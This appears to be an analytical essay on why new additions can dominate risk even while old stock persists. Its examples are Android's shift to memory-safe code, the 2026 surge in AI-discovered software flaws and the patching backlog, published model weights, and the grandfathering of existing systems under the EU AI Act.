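| 6% (like Norway's cars) | 39% | 6% | 1% |
| 20% | 71% | 20% | 2% |
| 70% (like AI chips in 2025) | 96% | 70% | 19% |

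In the first row, new units cause most of the harm only if each is at least 16 times as risky as an old one. In the last row, new units cause most of the harm unless each old unit is more than 2.3 times as risky as a new one.

### Safer new code in Android

Google's Android team cut its memory-safety flaws by changing how it wrote new code, and left most of its old code alone. These flaws are mistakes in how a program handles memory, and attackers can often use them to take control of a device. C and C++ allow these mistakes, while languages such as Rust and Kotlin prevent nearly all of them. The team began to favor the safer languages for new code around 2019. Google (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

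The stock of code changed much less. Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's own developers added only slightly more Rust than C++, net of deletions. Someone who judged Android's risk by the share of unsafe code would have missed most of the improvement.

The improvement came quickly because people find and fix flaws as code ages. If a flaw survives L years on average and the survival times follow an exponential curve, the number of flaws per line falls with age:

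h(a) = h(0)·e^(−a/L)

Google's simulation of the change uses a flaw lifetime of 2.5 years and a codebase that doubles every six years. If all the code were in unsafe languages, code under a year old would be 11% of the lines but contain 40% of the flaws, while code more than five years old would be 56% of the lines and contain 8% of the flaws.

In these numbers, code turns over at about 12% a year and flaws at 40%. If programmers stopped adding flaws, 14% of the original ones would remain after five years. A 2022 study by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which Google cites, found longer lifetimes for flaws. With those lifetimes, 29% would remain.

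Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 in its C and C++ code. The Rust estimate rests on one flaw in roughly five million lines, which the team caught before release. Rust code is also younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws. Neither problem comes close to closing the gap. Five flaws instead of one would still leave Rust's rate a thousand times lower. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, half of them surface within two years.

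All these figures count the flaws that people found in a year, which is a flow. Unless people search about equally well every year, the figures are not a good guide to the flaws that remain.

### AI and old flaws

AI models have made that assumption doubtful. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, report that the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed worldwide in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. They date the start of the surge to April, when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model. In July, Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in one monthly update.

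In October, officials in several countries warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that nearly 70% of websites use. Researchers had found them with help from an OpenAI model. The flaws had existed for decades and could let an attacker take over a web server without a password, according to *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026). The FBI advised operators to take sites offline if they couldn't update them at once (McHugh and Burrows, 2026, *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability*). In November, AI found flaws in Java code that banks, airlines and hospitals depend on, according to *AI is now finding bugs in the code that runs banks* (TechSpot, 2026).

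With a lifetime of 2.5 years, only about 1 flaw in 3,000 would survive for twenty years. With the longer lifetimes from the 2022 study, about 1 in 130 would. It would therefore not be surprising to find a few such flaws in a large body of code. But researchers can measure a flaw's lifetime only after somebody finds it, so their estimates leave out flaws that human searchers kept missing. Old components also tend to be widespread. PHP code that is twenty years old may have very few flaws, but any flaw it does have is on millions of servers.

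AI's effect on exposure depends on how fast people fix the flaws it finds. Suppose programmers add 100 flaws a year to a body of code, each flaw goes unnoticed for 2.5 years on average, and people fix every flaw they find. Now suppose AI cuts the average time to discovery to six months, but programmers can fix at most 150 flaws a year.

| Year | Flaws found | Undiscovered at year-end | Known but not yet fixed at year-end |
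|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 250 | 0 |
| 1 | 273 | 77 | 123 |
| 2 | 123 | 54 | 96 |
| 3 | 103 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The total number of flaws in the code falls every year, from 250 to 50. But if attackers are five times as likely to use a known flaw as an undiscovered one, exposure nearly triples in the first year, then falls to a fifth of its original level. Someone who saw only the 273 discoveries might think the code was getting worse.

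In this example, discoveries are fastest at the start, but the backlog keeps growing for about a year. Hendrix and Faler list a November report that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Even if that's right, the number of flaws waiting for a fix could still be rising.

A fix also protects only the systems whose owners install it. If owners update a tenth of the remaining vulnerable servers each day, 81% are still vulnerable after two days and 4% after thirty. An attacker who can turn a published flaw into a working attack in two days instead of thirty finds about nineteen times as many targets. Michael Leland of the security firm Island told Sabin that the gap between "vulnerable" and "exploitable" is "rapidly closing". Finding flaws also takes less skill than it used to. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software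 vulnerability before*, describes finding a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 sites used, in six hours, with two free AI models and no coding experience.

There is much less evidence of attacks than of discoveries of flaws. OpenAI said AI appeared to have found the PHP flaws before any attacker did. In October the security group Cisco Talos titled its quarterly review "Discovery ≠ Exploitation", and the risk-monitoring company Dataminr questioned whether a wave of breaches was arriving.

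The clearest costs so far come from the patching itself. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix what Mythos had found. Hendrix and Faler also write that a string of mid-November outages, at organizations including Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, suggests the rush to patch is breaking things. That is weaker evidence, because outages close together can have separate causes.

The first half of Android's strategy, writing new code in safer languages, looks at least as good as before, because it reduces the inflow of flaws no matter who is searching for them. The second half, leaving old code alone, now looks riskier, at least for widely used components that handle data from untrusted sources. Google's developers had already replaced some of these in the Chromium browser project, including the code that reads fonts and PNG images. If AI agents could rewrite code cheaply, this would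 be practical for much more old code.

The share of Android's reported flaws that involve memory safety could rise for a while if AI finds many old mistakes in C++ code at once. The 2025 figure predates the surge in discoveries, so we can't tell from it whether this has happened.

### Model weights that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers that a developer sets by training it, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. Developers who publish their weights can't recall the copies or force anyone to update them, whereas a company that only rents access to a model can switch it off.

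A ban on publishing new weights would leave every published model in use. US limits on chip exports to China likewise left the chips already there in use, but unlike weights, chips wear out. People could also keep copying the published models, so the number of copies could rise after the ban.

Most users would probably switch to a better model, but someone who wants one for fraud or hacking has a reason to keep an old one, especially if its safeguards have already been removed. How dangerous the old model remains depends on the type of harm. It becomes less useful for hacking once programmers have fixed the flaws it can find, but it can still write convincing scam emails just as well.

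Whether a ban on publishing new models is worthwhile depends on how fast new models become more dangerous. Suppose people download equal numbers of copies from each year's releases, and each year's models are three times as dangerous as the previous year's. The newest year's models then account for two-thirds of the exposure. A ban wouldn't reduce exposure on the day it began, but a year later exposure would be a third of what it would have been without the ban. If every year's models were equally dangerous and developers had been publishing for five years, the ban would reduce exposure a year later by only a sixth.

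A rule about use can cover copies of an AI system already in use, which a rule about releases can't. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned both supplying and using AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. However, the ban is part of the AI Act, which doesn't cover private, non-professional use, and authorities would struggle to detect what someone runs on their own computer.

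### Article 111 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for listed uses in areas such as recruitment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI that serves a safety function in regulated products. Suppliers must manage risks, document how the system works and allow for human oversight. Under the European Union's *Article 111* (2024), a high-risk system on the market before August 2, 2026 was exempt unless its design changed significantly after that date.

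The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act six days before the duties for listed uses were due to begin. It postponed those duties by 16 months and the duties for regulated products by a year. It also moved the exemption cut-off to the new starting dates, which gives suppliers 16 more months to put exempt systems for listed uses on the market and 24 more months for AI in regulated products.

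The table shows the rules after the amendment, including a separate deadline for large EU databases given in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

| Already on the market | Before | What the supplier must do |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses | December 2, 2027 | Comply only after a significant design change |
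| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Comply only after a significant design change |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The same dates | Comply by August 2, 2030 in any case |
| Parts of the EU's large-scale IT systems | August 2, 2027 | Comply by December 31, 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 | Comply by August 2, 2027 |
| Systems that generate text, images, audio or video | August 2, 2026 | Mark their output as AI-generated by December 2, 2026 |

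Only the top two rows have no final deadline. A private company's recruitment tool could remain exempt from the high-risk duties as long as its design doesn't change, but the Act's bans still apply to it.

The exemption also covers some systems that customers have yet to buy. According to a recital in the Omnibus (an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law), it applies to a type and model, not to individual units. If a supplier lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment tool in November 2027, it can sell the same version to new customers in 2030. The share of systems that meet the duties may therefore stay well below 100%, even among those sold after the deadline. Suppliers have a reason to launch products just before the cut-off, much as Norwegians rushed to register electric cars before a tax exemption shrank.

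The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The last duties begin to apply to new systems that year, but many systems already in use could still be exempt.

### What counts as a significant change

Recital 177 of the EU AI Act gives "significant change" the same meaning in substance as "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the supplier didn't plan for in the system's initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

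CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) applies the definition to a retailer that uses an AI tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. CERRE is a research center whose members include Apple and Microsoft. If the retailer starts using the tool to judge its own employees for promotion, and adds attendance data and video analysis, that is probably a substantial modification. It is less clear whether any of these changes would count:

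- using the tool for every job the company advertises
- retraining it on the latest twelve months of applications
- changing the scoring weights through the supplier's own settings
- replacing the general-purpose model underneath it with a newer one

The definition is also hard to apply to exempt systems. It compares a change with what the supplier foresaw in the initial assessment, but a recruitment tool sold before the duties began may never have had that assessment.

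How long the exempt stock lasts could depend on whether replacing a system's underlying model counts as a significant change. If 10% of the remaining exempt systems change significantly or go out of use each year, 59% of the original stock will still be exempt after five years. If suppliers replace models often and each replacement counts, the rate might be 60%, leaving only 1% exempt after five years. Counting replacements would bring old systems under the Act sooner, but it would also give suppliers a reason to delay updates, including ones that make systems safer.

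CERRE's hospital example also shows that the exposure formula would miss the effects of one system on another, because it adds up each system's risk separately. A hospital uses one AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and other systems use that score to advise on anaesthetic doses and set ward alarms. A routine update improves the scores for elderly patients but changes what a given score means, so the other systems may work less well even though nobody has changed them.

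### Two ways to misread the share of AI agents

Suppose electricity companies replace 5% of their applications a year, and half of the new ones include an AI agent. After one year, only 2.5% of all their applications have an agent, so the 50% is a poor measure of how many critical systems are exposed to agents' mistakes.

The installed share can also understate risk, because agents act on other systems. If 2.5% of installed applications have an agent, and each agent can change data in four older applications that have none, without overlap, then 12.5% of applications are exposed. Updates that add agents to existing software would raise the figure further. For critical systems, a count of what agents have permission to change would be more useful than the share of new or installed systems that have agents.

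Agents can pose a large risk even though only 2.5% of applications have one. If an application with an agent is 39 times as likely to cause an incident as one without, that 2.5% causes half of all incidents. Android's code showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, as recent lines were a small share of the code but contained a large share of the flaws.

Estimating risk from incident counts requires the installed share, which is the percentage of applications in use that have agents. If applications with agents cause half of a company's incidents, they are no riskier than the others when they make up half of all its applications, but 39 times as risky when they make up 2.5%.
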